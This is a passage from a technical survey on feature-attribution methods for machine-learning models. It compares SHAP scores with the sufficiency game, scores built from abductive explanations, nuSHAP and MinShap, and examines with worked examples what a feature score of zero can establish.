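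The dummy axiom for features also holds, because a functionally irrelevant feature is locally irrelevant at every instance. The table compares the new scores with SHAP scores on some of the earlier counterexamples.

| Example | Features | SHAP scores | Sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature classifier at (0,0,1,1) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 13/192, −1/64, 13/192, 85/192 | 1/6, 0, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Refused loan | Income, credit record, guarantor | −5/12, −1/24, 1/12 | 1, 0, 0 |
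| Silent alarm | Power switch, each of three sensors | 11/64, −23/192 | 0, 1/3 |
| Two-feature tree at (1,1) | 1, 2 | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |

The new scores give a useful answer to the technician who wants to know why the alarm is silent. Like relevance, they don't depend on how likely each input is.

One could instead give a coalition the value 1 if changing its features can alter the class. Létoffé and colleagues prove that this game has the same Shapley values. Suppose we fix the features one by one and the prediction becomes certain at feature i. If we then release them in reverse order, the class can first change when we release i. Feature i therefore gets the credit for an order in one game whenever it gets the credit for the reversed order in the other. Feature 4's score of 2/3 measures its part in both changing the prediction and guaranteeing it.

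### Three properties of a value function

Létoffé and colleagues ask a value function to have three properties:

- Compliance with relevancy: a feature scores zero exactly when it is locally irrelevant.
- Value independence: renaming the classes doesn't change the scores. In the strong form, one can even merge classes, as long as no other class merges with the instance's.
- Numerical neutrality: the game also works for classes that aren't numbers.

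The sufficiency game has all three properties because it depends only on whether each output matches the instance's output. The usual game, which is based on average outputs, has none of them.

They also describe a similarity game, in which a coalition's value is calculated from the inputs that agree with the instance on the coalition's features. The value is the share of those inputs that have the instance's class. This game has the second and third properties but not the first. For a Boolean classifier and an instance of class 1, it is the usual game, so feature 2 of the four-feature classifier still scores −1/64. For an instance of class 0, the scores are those of the usual game with their signs reversed, so the alarm's power switch still has the largest score in absolute terms.

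The similarity game is easy to use because the existing SHAP software can run on a function that returns 1 for the instance's class and 0 for any other. Létoffé and colleagues tested this on six small decision trees, with a total of 112 instances. The ordinary software scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of them, and the modified version never did. But these trees had more than two classes, and the alarm shows that the modification can't fix every Boolean classifier.

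For a model that returns numbers, the scores also depend on how large a difference in output must be to count as a change. Létoffé and colleagues set this threshold to 1/2 for the two-feature tree and report that only feature 1 is relevant. This is a slip, because under their definition a difference of exactly 1/2 doesn't count, so x2 = 1 also guarantees the prediction and each feature scores 1/2. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* contains the same slip. The scores of 1 and 0 in the table require a threshold below 1/2.

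### Scores from lists of abductive explanations

Other researchers compute scores directly from the list of abductive explanations, the sufficient sets from which no feature can be dropped. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, describe three such scores that Biradar and colleagues had studied under the name "axiomatic aggregations":

- The Holler-Packel score is the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature.
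- The Deegan-Packel score divides the credit equally among the abductive explanations, then equally among the features in each.
- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature. The earlier responsibility score used contingency sets instead.

The first two scores and the Banzhaf index come from the study of voting power. In the sufficiency game, a feature's Banzhaf index is the share of coalitions of the other features whose value rises from 0 to 1 when that feature joins. The table gives all these scores for the four-feature classifier at (0,0,1,1).

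| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, sufficiency game | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Banzhaf index, sufficiency game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Holler-Packel | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* generalises Biradar and colleagues' "null feature" axiom to "consistency with relevancy", which requires a feature's score to be non-zero exactly when the feature is relevant. Létoffé and colleagues consider this property mandatory, and all five scores have it.

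The five scores also satisfy the null player axiom, but for the last three the axiom isn't why irrelevant features score zero. Létoffé and colleagues derive those three scores from a game in which only the abductive explanations are worth 1. In that game, adding feature 2 to {1,4} lowers the value from 1 to 0, because {1,2,4} isn't minimal. Feature 2 is irrelevant, but it is not a null player. It scores zero only because the formulas leave out explanations that don't contain it. Its Shapley value in that game would be −1/6, so a Shapley score that gives irrelevant features zero has to count all the sufficient sets, not just the minimal ones.

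A score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features can still rank the relevant ones oddly. Suppose the abductive explanations are {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. The Holler-Packel score gives 2/3 to each of features 2 to 5 but only 1/3 to feature 1, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction. In the sufficiency game, the Shapley value of feature 1 is 17/21, and the other six features share the remaining 4/21.

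The responsibility index has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the size of the smallest explanation containing a feature. In another example, feature 2 belongs to ten explanations of three features each, while features 1 and 8 form a single explanation. The index gives 1/2 to feature 1 and 1/3 to feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues think feature 2 should rank higher, and it does under the Shapley values of the sufficiency game, which are 5/14 for feature 2 and 4/21 for feature 1.

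### Choosing a power index

Naudot and colleagues explain that power indices differ mainly in how much weight they give each coalition. With eight players, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/8 to the empty coalition and 1/280 to each coalition of three, while the Banzhaf index gives 1/128 to every coalition. All the weights in both indices are positive, so in the sufficiency game the two indices assign zero to the same features. However, the Banzhaf index doesn't divide up a fixed total, and its scores for the four-feature classifier add up to 5/4.

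The Owen value, which their guide also covers, can assign zero to a relevant feature. An analyst first groups the features, for instance by source or meaning, and the Owen value then averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. Suppose the analyst groups features 3 and 4 of the four-feature classifier. At (0,0,1,1), feature 1 settles the prediction only if it arrives after feature 4 and before feature 3, which the grouping rules out. Feature 1 therefore has an Owen value of 0, although it is locally relevant. Features 3 and 4 have values of 1/4 and 3/4. So whether the scores comply with relevancy depends on the index as well as the game.

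Another option is to treat a group of features as one player, which suits a colour that the dataset encodes as four yes/no indicators. Naudot and colleagues warn that each way of grouping features creates a different game, so scores from different groupings aren't comparable.

### Counting excluded adversarial examples

The sufficiency game gives the same value to a coalition that nearly guarantees a prediction and one that contributes nothing to it. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) propose a finer measure based on counting adversarial examples. An adversarial example here is an input that gets a different class and differs from the instance being explained in exactly the features of some contrastive explanation. Fixing any one of those features rules the example out. A coalition's value is the number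 of adversarial examples it rules out, divided by the number of contrastive explanations.

The paper describes these adversarial examples as having the minimal Hamming distance from the instance, but its formulas include every contrastive explanation, whatever its size. If they included only the smallest ones, the relevant features 1 and 3 would score zero at (0,0,1,1). In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues specify that the changes have to be subset-minimal, not the fewest possible.

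The Shapley values of this game have a simple formula. If there are n contrastive explanations and w(Y) is the number of adversarial examples for the explanation Y, feature i scores

(1/n) × Σ w(Y) / |Y|

where the sum runs over the contrastive explanations Y that contain i. The game is a sum of n smaller games, one for each Y. In each smaller game, whichever member of Y arrives first adds w(Y)/n and the others add nothing. By symmetry the members share this amount equally, by the null player axiom everyone else gets zero, and by additivity the shares add up across games. The Banzhaf version replaces |Y| with 2^(|Y|−1).

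A feature that belongs to no contrastive explanation is a null player and scores zero. Every other feature raises the value of the empty coalition and never lowers the value of another, so its score is positive. These scores are therefore also consistent with relevancy.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the extra detail with three features that have three, two and three possible values. For their instance, any two of the features guarantee the prediction, so the sufficiency game gives each a score of 1/3. But one adversarial example changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. The new scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1. With binary features this extra detail disappears, because there is only one way to change every feature in a set, so each contrastive explanation has exactly one adversarial example.

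Counting examples can also produce a questionable ranking. In another of their cases, the contrastive explanations are {1}, with one adversarial example, and {2,3}, with five. Features 2 and 3 each score 5/4 and feature 1 scores 1/2, even though changing feature 1 alone alters the prediction and every sufficient set must contain it.

These scores take polynomial time to compute for decision trees, because a tree has few contrastive explanations, though it can have exponentially many abductive ones. Huang and colleagues construct trees with 3k features that have 2k contrastive explanations and 2ᵏ abductive ones at the same instance. With 60 features, such a tree has 40 contrastive explanations and more than a million abductive ones.

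In their experiments, computing the scores took less than a hundredth of a second per instance for decision trees. For boosted trees trained on a dataset of vehicles, it took about 493 seconds, compared with 0.001 seconds for the SHAP software. The experiments estimated each w(Y) as a proportion from 5,000 random inputs that differ from the instance only in features from Y. For a contrastive explanation with 15 binary features, only one such input in 32,768 is an adversarial example. The sample has about an 86% chance of missing it, so a relevant feature could receive an estimated score of zero.

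Huang and colleagues also compared the rankings from different methods using rank-biased overlap. They measured the overlap among the top one, two, three, four and five features, and weighted these overlaps by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The mean overlap between their Shapley-based scores and the Deegan-Packel scores ranged from 0.08 on a wine dataset to 0.79 on a software-defect dataset. Two methods can therefore identify exactly the same features as irrelevant but rank different features highest.

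### What the redesigned scores lose

The refused loan's SHAP scores add up to −3/8, the difference between the refusal and the bank's average approval rate. Scores in the sufficiency game add up to 1 for every prediction of every model, so they don't show how unusual an output is. They are also never negative, and the guarantor's score of zero doesn't show that having a guarantor counted in the applicant's favour.

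The sufficiency game's scores are also not linear in the model. Consider two models that return x1 and x2 − x1, at the instance (1,1), where any change in output counts as a difference. The features score 1 and 0 for the first model and 1/2 each for the second, which add up to 3/2 and 1/2. But the sum of the two models returns x2, for which the scores are 0 and 1. The Shapley value is still additive over games, but adding two models doesn't add their sufficiency games. An analyst therefore can't explain a forest by averaging the scores of its trees, although this works for SHAP scores when the forest's output is the average of the trees' outputs.

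The most serious loss is probably information about the size of each feature's effect. Suppose a model with binary features returns 100·x1 + x2. At (1,1), the SHAP scores are 50 and 1/2. In the sufficiency game, each feature scores 1/2 if every change in output counts, because both are needed to guarantee the exact output. If changes of 1 or less don't count, the scores are 1 and 0. No threshold recovers the ratio of 100 to 1. Similarly, in a linear classifier whose features can take any real value, every feature with a non-zero weight gets the same score, because all of them are needed to guarantee the predicted class.

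The scores are also hard to compute, because a feature's score shows whether it is locally relevant, and deciding that is NP-complete even for some circuits whose exact SHAP scores are quick to compute. Given the full table of inputs and classes, computing the scores takes time polynomial in the table's size, but the table doubles in size with each added binary feature.

### nuSHAP

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, a program that estimates the sufficiency game's Shapley values. It uses a 2009 algorithm by Castro, Gómez and Tejada that draws random orders of the features. For each order, the program finds which feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one as features are added in that order. A feature's estimated score is the share of orders in which it does this. A locally irrelevant feature never does, so its estimate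 is exactly zero however few orders the program draws.

A relevant feature can also get an estimate of zero, because it may never be decisive in the orders drawn. In the experiments, the program's settings limited the error to 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a true score of up to 0.0015. This matters most for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The scores of all the pixels add up to 1, so the average score is about 0.0013, less than the permitted error. Unless a few pixels account for most of the total, much of the ranking could be noise.

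Checking sufficiency over the whole feature space would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it on a sample of inputs, which is fast and doesn't require access to the model's internals. For real-valued features, the user can set how close a sampled value must be to the instance's value to count as a match.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 MNIST images. Both programs used the same sampled inputs. The table shows the mean rank-biased overlap between their rankings, with SHAP scores ranked from highest to lowest, and the average time per instance. The column for random rankings gives the overlap expected if one ranking were in random order.

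| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
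| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The paper concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. This fits the MNIST results and nearly fits those for coil2000, but it does not fit the rest. The mean overlap was higher than for random rankings on every dataset except MNIST, and on spambase it was about thirteen times as high. Ranking the SHAP scores by absolute value raises the mean overlap for dna from 0.17 to 0.43.

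Even identical rankings can't reach an overlap of 1, because the five weights add up to only 31/32, or 0.97. This explains why the overlap was never 1, which also surprises Marques-Silva and colleagues. For iris, which has four features, the limit is 0.94. The highest overlaps on iris, mux6 and corral equalled these limits, so at least one instance in each dataset probably had identical rankings.

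Low overlap doesn't show that the SHAP software is wrong either. Marques-Silva and colleagues treat nuSHAP as the standard because it is "*guaranteed* not to mislead", but compliance with relevancy determines only which features score zero. The Deegan-Packel scores and the scores based on adversarial examples both comply, yet their mean overlap was as low as 0.08. A count of irrelevant features that the SHAP software ranked above relevant ones would have been better evidence.

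nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets, mostly those with many features. Since it reused inputs that the SHAP software had already generated, its times probably leave out some of the work that a user starting from nothing would have to do.

As with any sample-based explanation, the guarantee applies only to the sample. This limitation matters least for the mux6 and corral datasets, which each have six binary features and so only 64 possible inputs, almost all of which were in the samples. For MNIST, the samples averaged 2,930 images, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a pixel's score of zero shows very little about the neural network itself.

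## What a score of zero can establish, 2021 to 2026

Under the dummy axiom, a feature the model ignores must score zero. People often assume the converse, and drop a feature or declare it harmless because its score is zero or close to it. An exact score of zero proves local irrelevance in the sufficiency game, where contributions are never negative, but not with SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

### How a feature can matter and still score zero

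Suppose a model predicts the change in a patient's health as x1(1 − 2·x2), where x1 is the dose of a drug and x2 is 1 if the patient has a gene variant and 0 otherwise. A full dose (x1 = 1) raises the prediction by 1 for patients without the variant and lowers it by 1 for patients with it. The baseline is (0,0), and the input is (1,1), a patient who has the variant and takes a full dose.

In the baseline game, the empty coalition is worth 0, the drug alone 1, the variant alone 0, and both together −1. The drug contributes 1 when added to the empty coalition and −1 when added to the variant. These contributions average to zero, so the drug's Shapley value is zero, while the variant's is −1. Yet stopping the drug would raise this patient's prediction from −1 to 0.

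Integrated Gradients gives the same two scores if the model accepts values of x2 between 0 and 1. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the patient, the derivative with respect to the dose is 1 − 2t. This is positive for the first half of the path and negative for the second, so the two halves cancel.

A feature can also score zero because its value is ordinary. In a linear model, for example, an applicant of exactly average age gets an interventional score of zero for age, however large the weight on age.

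### Zeros across a whole dataset

Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over many inputs and discard the features with the smallest averages. Taking absolute values keeps the scores of different inputs from cancelling each other, but effects can still cancel within a single score. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct an example where the data lie on a ring in the plane. Feature 1 has an interventional score of zero at every point of the ring, although the function depends on it there.

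The same thing can happen with only eight possible inputs. Suppose a company's model rates deliveries by depot and shift. Depots A and C work only by day and depots B and D only by night, so only four combinations occur, all equally often. The ratings in brackets are for the other four.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | (−3) | −1 | (3) |
| Night | (−3) | 1 | (3) | −1 |

For a day delivery from depot A, the empty coalition is worth 0, the average rating of real deliveries. If we fix the depot and draw the shift from the data, the rating is 1 or −3 equally often, so the depot alone is worth −1. The shift alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 1. The depot therefore adds −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score, the average of the two, is zero.

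The depot also scores zero for the other three kinds of real delivery, and the shift gets all the credit. But on each shift, half the real deliveries are rated 1 and half −1, depending only on the depot.

The impossible combinations cause the problem, but scoring them also reveals it. For example, the depot scores −2 for a night delivery from A. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero at every combination of values that each occur in the data if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature at any of those combinations. The dummy axiom therefore has a valid converse, but it requires zeros at all these combinations, including those missing from the data.

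If the features are independent, this follows from Harsanyi's dividends. At each input, a feature's score is the sum of the dividends of all the sets containing it, each divided by the size of its set. These dividends average zero over the inputs, and those of different sets are uncorrelated. The score can therefore be zero at every input only if all these dividends are too, which means the model doesn't depend on the feature.

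In practice, the remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a small average score on the shuffled data limits how much removing the feature can change the model's output. This holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for estimating SHAP scores, even when its estimates are inaccurate. But shuffling can give a large score to a feature that matters only at impossible inputs, so the analyst may keep features that make no difference to real data.

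### Irrelevant in which sense?

A valid inference from a score of zero must still be about a particular kind of irrelevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) calls each kind a "null", after the null hypothesis in statistics.

| Null | A feature is null if... |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing it alone never changes the model's output |
| Marginal statistical | it is independent of the outcome |
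| Conditional statistical | it is independent of the outcome once all other features are known |
| Risk-based | leaving it out doesn't raise the lowest expected error that a chosen class of models can reach |
| Causal | intervening on it doesn't change the distribution of the outcome |

The functional null is functional irrelevance, and the conditional statistical null is the absence of strong relevance. Raskutti and colleagues prove a lemma that these two coincide under four conditions:

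- The outcome is exactly f(X), with no noise.
- The output varies without jumps as the feature changes (formally, f is absolutely continuous in the feature).
- Given the other features, the feature has a probability density that is positive almost everywhere on its range.
- The other features never determine the feature completely.

If f ignores a feature, the other features determine the outcome, so the feature is conditionally null. Conversely, suppose the feature is conditionally null. Once the other features are fixed, the outcome can't vary with this one, so f is constant over almost all the values the feature can take. Because f has no jumps, it is constant over the remaining values too.

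That condition also rules out most classifiers, whose output jumps from one class to another. When a classifier's features are discrete, the earlier condition that every input has positive probability is enough.

The conditional and functional definitions of a null feature can give different results when features are copies, as in the exclusive-or of duplicates. In one of the paper's examples, X2 always equals X1, and the outcome is ½X1 + ½X2. Each feature is conditionally null given the other, but neither is functionally null.

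The marginal statistical and causal nulls coincide if an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, as in a clinical trial. The risk-based and conditional nulls coincide if the class of models is rich enough and the measure of error is lowest only for the true probabilities. They can differ if the class is too limited. For example, let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, and let X2 and the outcome both equal X1². X2 is conditionally null because X1 determines it, but the best linear model is less accurate without it.

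Raskutti and colleagues then distinguish the null that a method targets from the null that it identifies. A method identifies a null if, with unlimited data, its score is zero exactly when the null holds.

| Method | Null it targets | Does a zero prove the null? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the outcome | Marginal statistical | Yes |
| Correlation with the outcome | Marginal statistical | No: if Y = X² and X is standard normal, the correlation is zero |
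| LOCO, the rise in the lowest achievable error when the feature is left out | Risk-based | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Functional, along the path | No: derivatives can cancel |
| Causal Shapley values | Causal | No: contributions can cancel |

For causal Shapley values, they point out that nobody has established how often cancellation happens in practice.

Partial dependence, another common method, plots the model's average output against one feature. For the model x1·x2, with independent features that average zero, the plot for x1 is flat. A flat plot therefore proves only that the average effect is zero.

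Raskutti and colleagues saw a different kind of misleading zero in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They explained ten images of a 0, including the five that the network classified with the highest confidence. For those five, the derivative of the output was close to zero at every pixel, because the output was so near its maximum that small changes hardly moved it. Integrated Gradients still gave these images substantial scores, because its path passes through inputs that the network classifies with lower confidence.

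### Useless features with positive scores

Feature selection, or choosing which features a model should keep, raises the opposite problem. Suppose a river has three gauges, with a town below the last one. The flow at the top gauge has a variance of 1, and on each stretch after that, tributaries add an independent random amount with the same variance. Once the bottom gauge's reading is known, the other two add no information about the flow in the town.

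Raskutti and colleagues take this chain example from Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*. A coalition's value is how much it reduces the expected squared error of the prediction. This is 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the lowest gauge in the coalition is the top, middle or bottom one. The top gauge adds 1 in the two orders where it comes first and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The middle gauge gets 5/6 and the bottom one 11/6. The upper two gauges are useless to the full model, but their Shapley values are positive because they improve predictions in coalitions that lack the bottom gauge.

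Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, use toy games to argue that the axioms can work against selecting features. Symmetry, for example, gives identical features equal credit, which is fair, but a good selection may need to keep only one of them. Suppose two identical thermometers are worth 20 points of accuracy, together or alone, and a barometer adds 6. The Shapley values are 10, 10 and 6. Someone who keeps the two highest-scoring instruments keeps both thermometers and gets 20 points, when one thermometer and the barometer would have given 26.

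The null player axiom doesn't settle what to do with copies, because each thermometer adds 20 points to the empty coalition. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a version of the axiom for methods that output a set of features instead of scores. This version requires that some best set leaves out any feature that contributes nothing, and it doesn't settle what to do with copies either.

*Feature Importance* (2023) questions why axioms for a model's features should refer to every submodel. The river example gives this objection some support. If the bottom gauge is always available, it isn't clear why the accuracy of predictions made without it should matter.

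### MinShap

Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap uses the same coalitions as the Shapley value but scores each feature by its smallest contribution instead of its average. In the river example, the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only the bottom gauge.

They claim that a feature's smallest contribution is zero exactly when it adds nothing to the set of all other features. If it adds nothing to that set, its smallest contribution must be zero, because contributions in this game are never negative. The converse needs a condition called null monotonicity, under which a feature that adds nothing to a coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. A feature that contributes zero to any coalition then also contributes zero to the set of all other features.

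Exclusive-or violates the condition because neither feature adds anything until the other is known. MinShap therefore gives both a score of zero, and an analyst who relied on those scores would discard the only two features that matter.

Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from two assumptions about the causal graph of the features and the outcome: the outcome doesn't influence any feature, and variables are independent only where the graph implies it, which rules out exclusive-or. But the derivation has a gap. Suppose a car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and the outcome is whether the fuel warning light is on. On its own, the state of the battery doesn't help predict the light. But once we know that the car won't start, a flat battery makes an empty tank less likely, so the state of the battery does help predict the light.

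MinShap's conclusion still holds, because the battery again adds nothing once the tank's level is known. Under the two assumptions, a feature that adds something to the full set must influence the outcome directly, and therefore adds something to every coalition.

Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated models with 20 features, running each 100 times with 3,000 data points. They measured stability by the average overlap between the sets of features selected in different runs, where 1 means identical sets. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and LOCO between 0.67 and 0.74. Running LOCO on many subsamples and keeping the features it chose most often made it about as stable as MinShap, but took much longer.

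*Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection* (2026) also applies the minimum to games in which every coalition either wins or loses, so a feature's score, its smallest contribution, is −1, 0 or 1. A score of −1 means that the feature turns some winning coalition into a losing one, and a score of 1 means that it turns every losing coalition into a winning one. Zero covers every other case, including features that help to predict the outcome.

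### Ten simulated datasets

Raskutti and colleagues compared the methods on ten kinds of simulated data. Each kind had 18 features, six with a designed role and twelve that were pure noise. They generated seven datasets of each kind at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 data points). When a method needed a model to explain, they usually gave it the true function so that training errors wouldn't affect the scores. Four of the designs separate the nulls especially clearly.

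| Design | Features in question | Null | Not null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of pairs | All six | Marginal | Conditional, risk-based, functional, causal |
| Near-copies of the features that matter | The near-copies | Conditional, risk-based, functional, causal | Marginal |
| Causal chains, like the river | All but the last link | Conditional, risk-based, functional | Marginal, causal |
| Noisy squares of the features that matter, linear models only | The squares | Conditional, functional, causal | Marginal, risk-based |

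Correlation missed the exclusive-or features and credited the near-copies. SAGE, a Shapley method that values coalitions by prediction error, did worst on the chains, where it credited the earlier links. MinShap used the same coalitions and gave those links no credit.

But MinShap also gave zero to all six features in the exclusive-or design and to all six in the design with near-copies. The zeros in the near-copy design came from estimation noise, not from null monotonicity. A feature adds very little once its near-copy is present, and the smallest of many noisy estimates of a small number tends to be zero or less.

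Partial dependence did well on exclusive-or, which is surprising because its plots should be flat there, even for the features that determine the output. This is probably due to sampling error. Raskutti and colleagues measured the share of the total score that went to null features. The true function ignores these features, so their plots are perfectly flat, and even a tiny slope in the other features' plots gives those features the whole total.

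They also applied twelve methods to real data on 461 tumours, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. A random forest distinguished the two types reasonably well from 300 molecular measurements, with an area under the curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MinShap gave all 300 measurements a score of zero. Many of them are strongly correlated with another one (the median of each measurement's strongest correlation was 0.72), so removing any one might not make the forest less accurate, but removing them all plainly would. Zeros for several features, each calculated with the others present, don't justify discarding those features together.

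### Inferring a model's behaviour from its scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, no complete and linear attribution method can infer how a model behaves better than random guessing. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and neural networks are easily rich enough.

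A model with one feature shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the instance 1. By completeness, the feature's score is then f(1) − f(0). The functions x − x², x² − x and 0 are all zero at both points, so the feature scores zero in each. But at the instance, x − x² is falling, x² − x is rising, and the zero function is flat.

Suppose someone sees only the score and has to guess whether the output is rising or falling at the instance. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right with probability p for x² − x and 1 − p for x − x². These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person hadn't seen the score. By linearity, the argument also holds for models that add up separate functions of many features.

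The result depends on how much one already knows about the model. If the model is linear and the instance and the baseline differ in a feature, a score of zero proves that the feature's weight is zero. The result also does not contradict the theorem about discarding features, which uses the scores at every input instead of one.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, comparing the outputs of two queries, at 1 and 1.01, would distinguish all three functions.

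*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down what the model could be doing more than the prediction alone does. Derivatives of piecewise constant functions fail this test. For example, a decision tree that returns classes has a derivative of zero with respect to every numerical feature at almost every input, whether or not it uses the feature.

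Correlated features limit what a ranking can establish, as well as what a score of zero can. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove with machine-checked theorems that no complete ranking of collinear features can be both faithful and stable. For two collinear features, either order is equally likely. Caraker et al. resolve this by averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models.

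### Tests on trained models

These results don't establish how often a low score misleads someone in practice. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) investigated this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester checks that the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. One of the paper's five tests changes the features that an explanation ranks as least important, then checks that neither the prediction nor the explanation changes by more than a set tolerance.

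They used two regression datasets, one of Californian house prices with 8 features and one of wine quality with 11. They trained 85 models from six families on each dataset and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They explained each model's predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model around each instance, and ran the tests on 50 inputs. The table shows the average share of low-ranked features that failed the test.

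| Dataset | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| California housing | 33.4% | 30.3% |
| Wine quality | 28.1% | 26.0% |

Another test compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features. In 6% of the housing cases, with either SHAP or LIME, changing the top feature moved the prediction less than changing the bottom one. For wine, whose features are more entangled, this happened in 26% of cases with SHAP and 20% with LIME.

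Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the explanation was wrong. Every feature may matter to some extent, but one still has to rank last. A feature that matters little overall can also interact with others at particular inputs. Shifting one feature may produce an unrealistic input, and the results depend on the size of the shift, which they chose from preliminary experiments. They tested only two fairly small datasets and no deep networks.

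Some failures would occur even if every SHAP score were exact, because a feature at its average value can score near zero in a model that relies on it. The test also counts changes in the explanation, so the 26% to 33% includes features that may not have affected the prediction. And a low-ranked feature can have a nonzero score, so the test doesn't check the dummy axiom.
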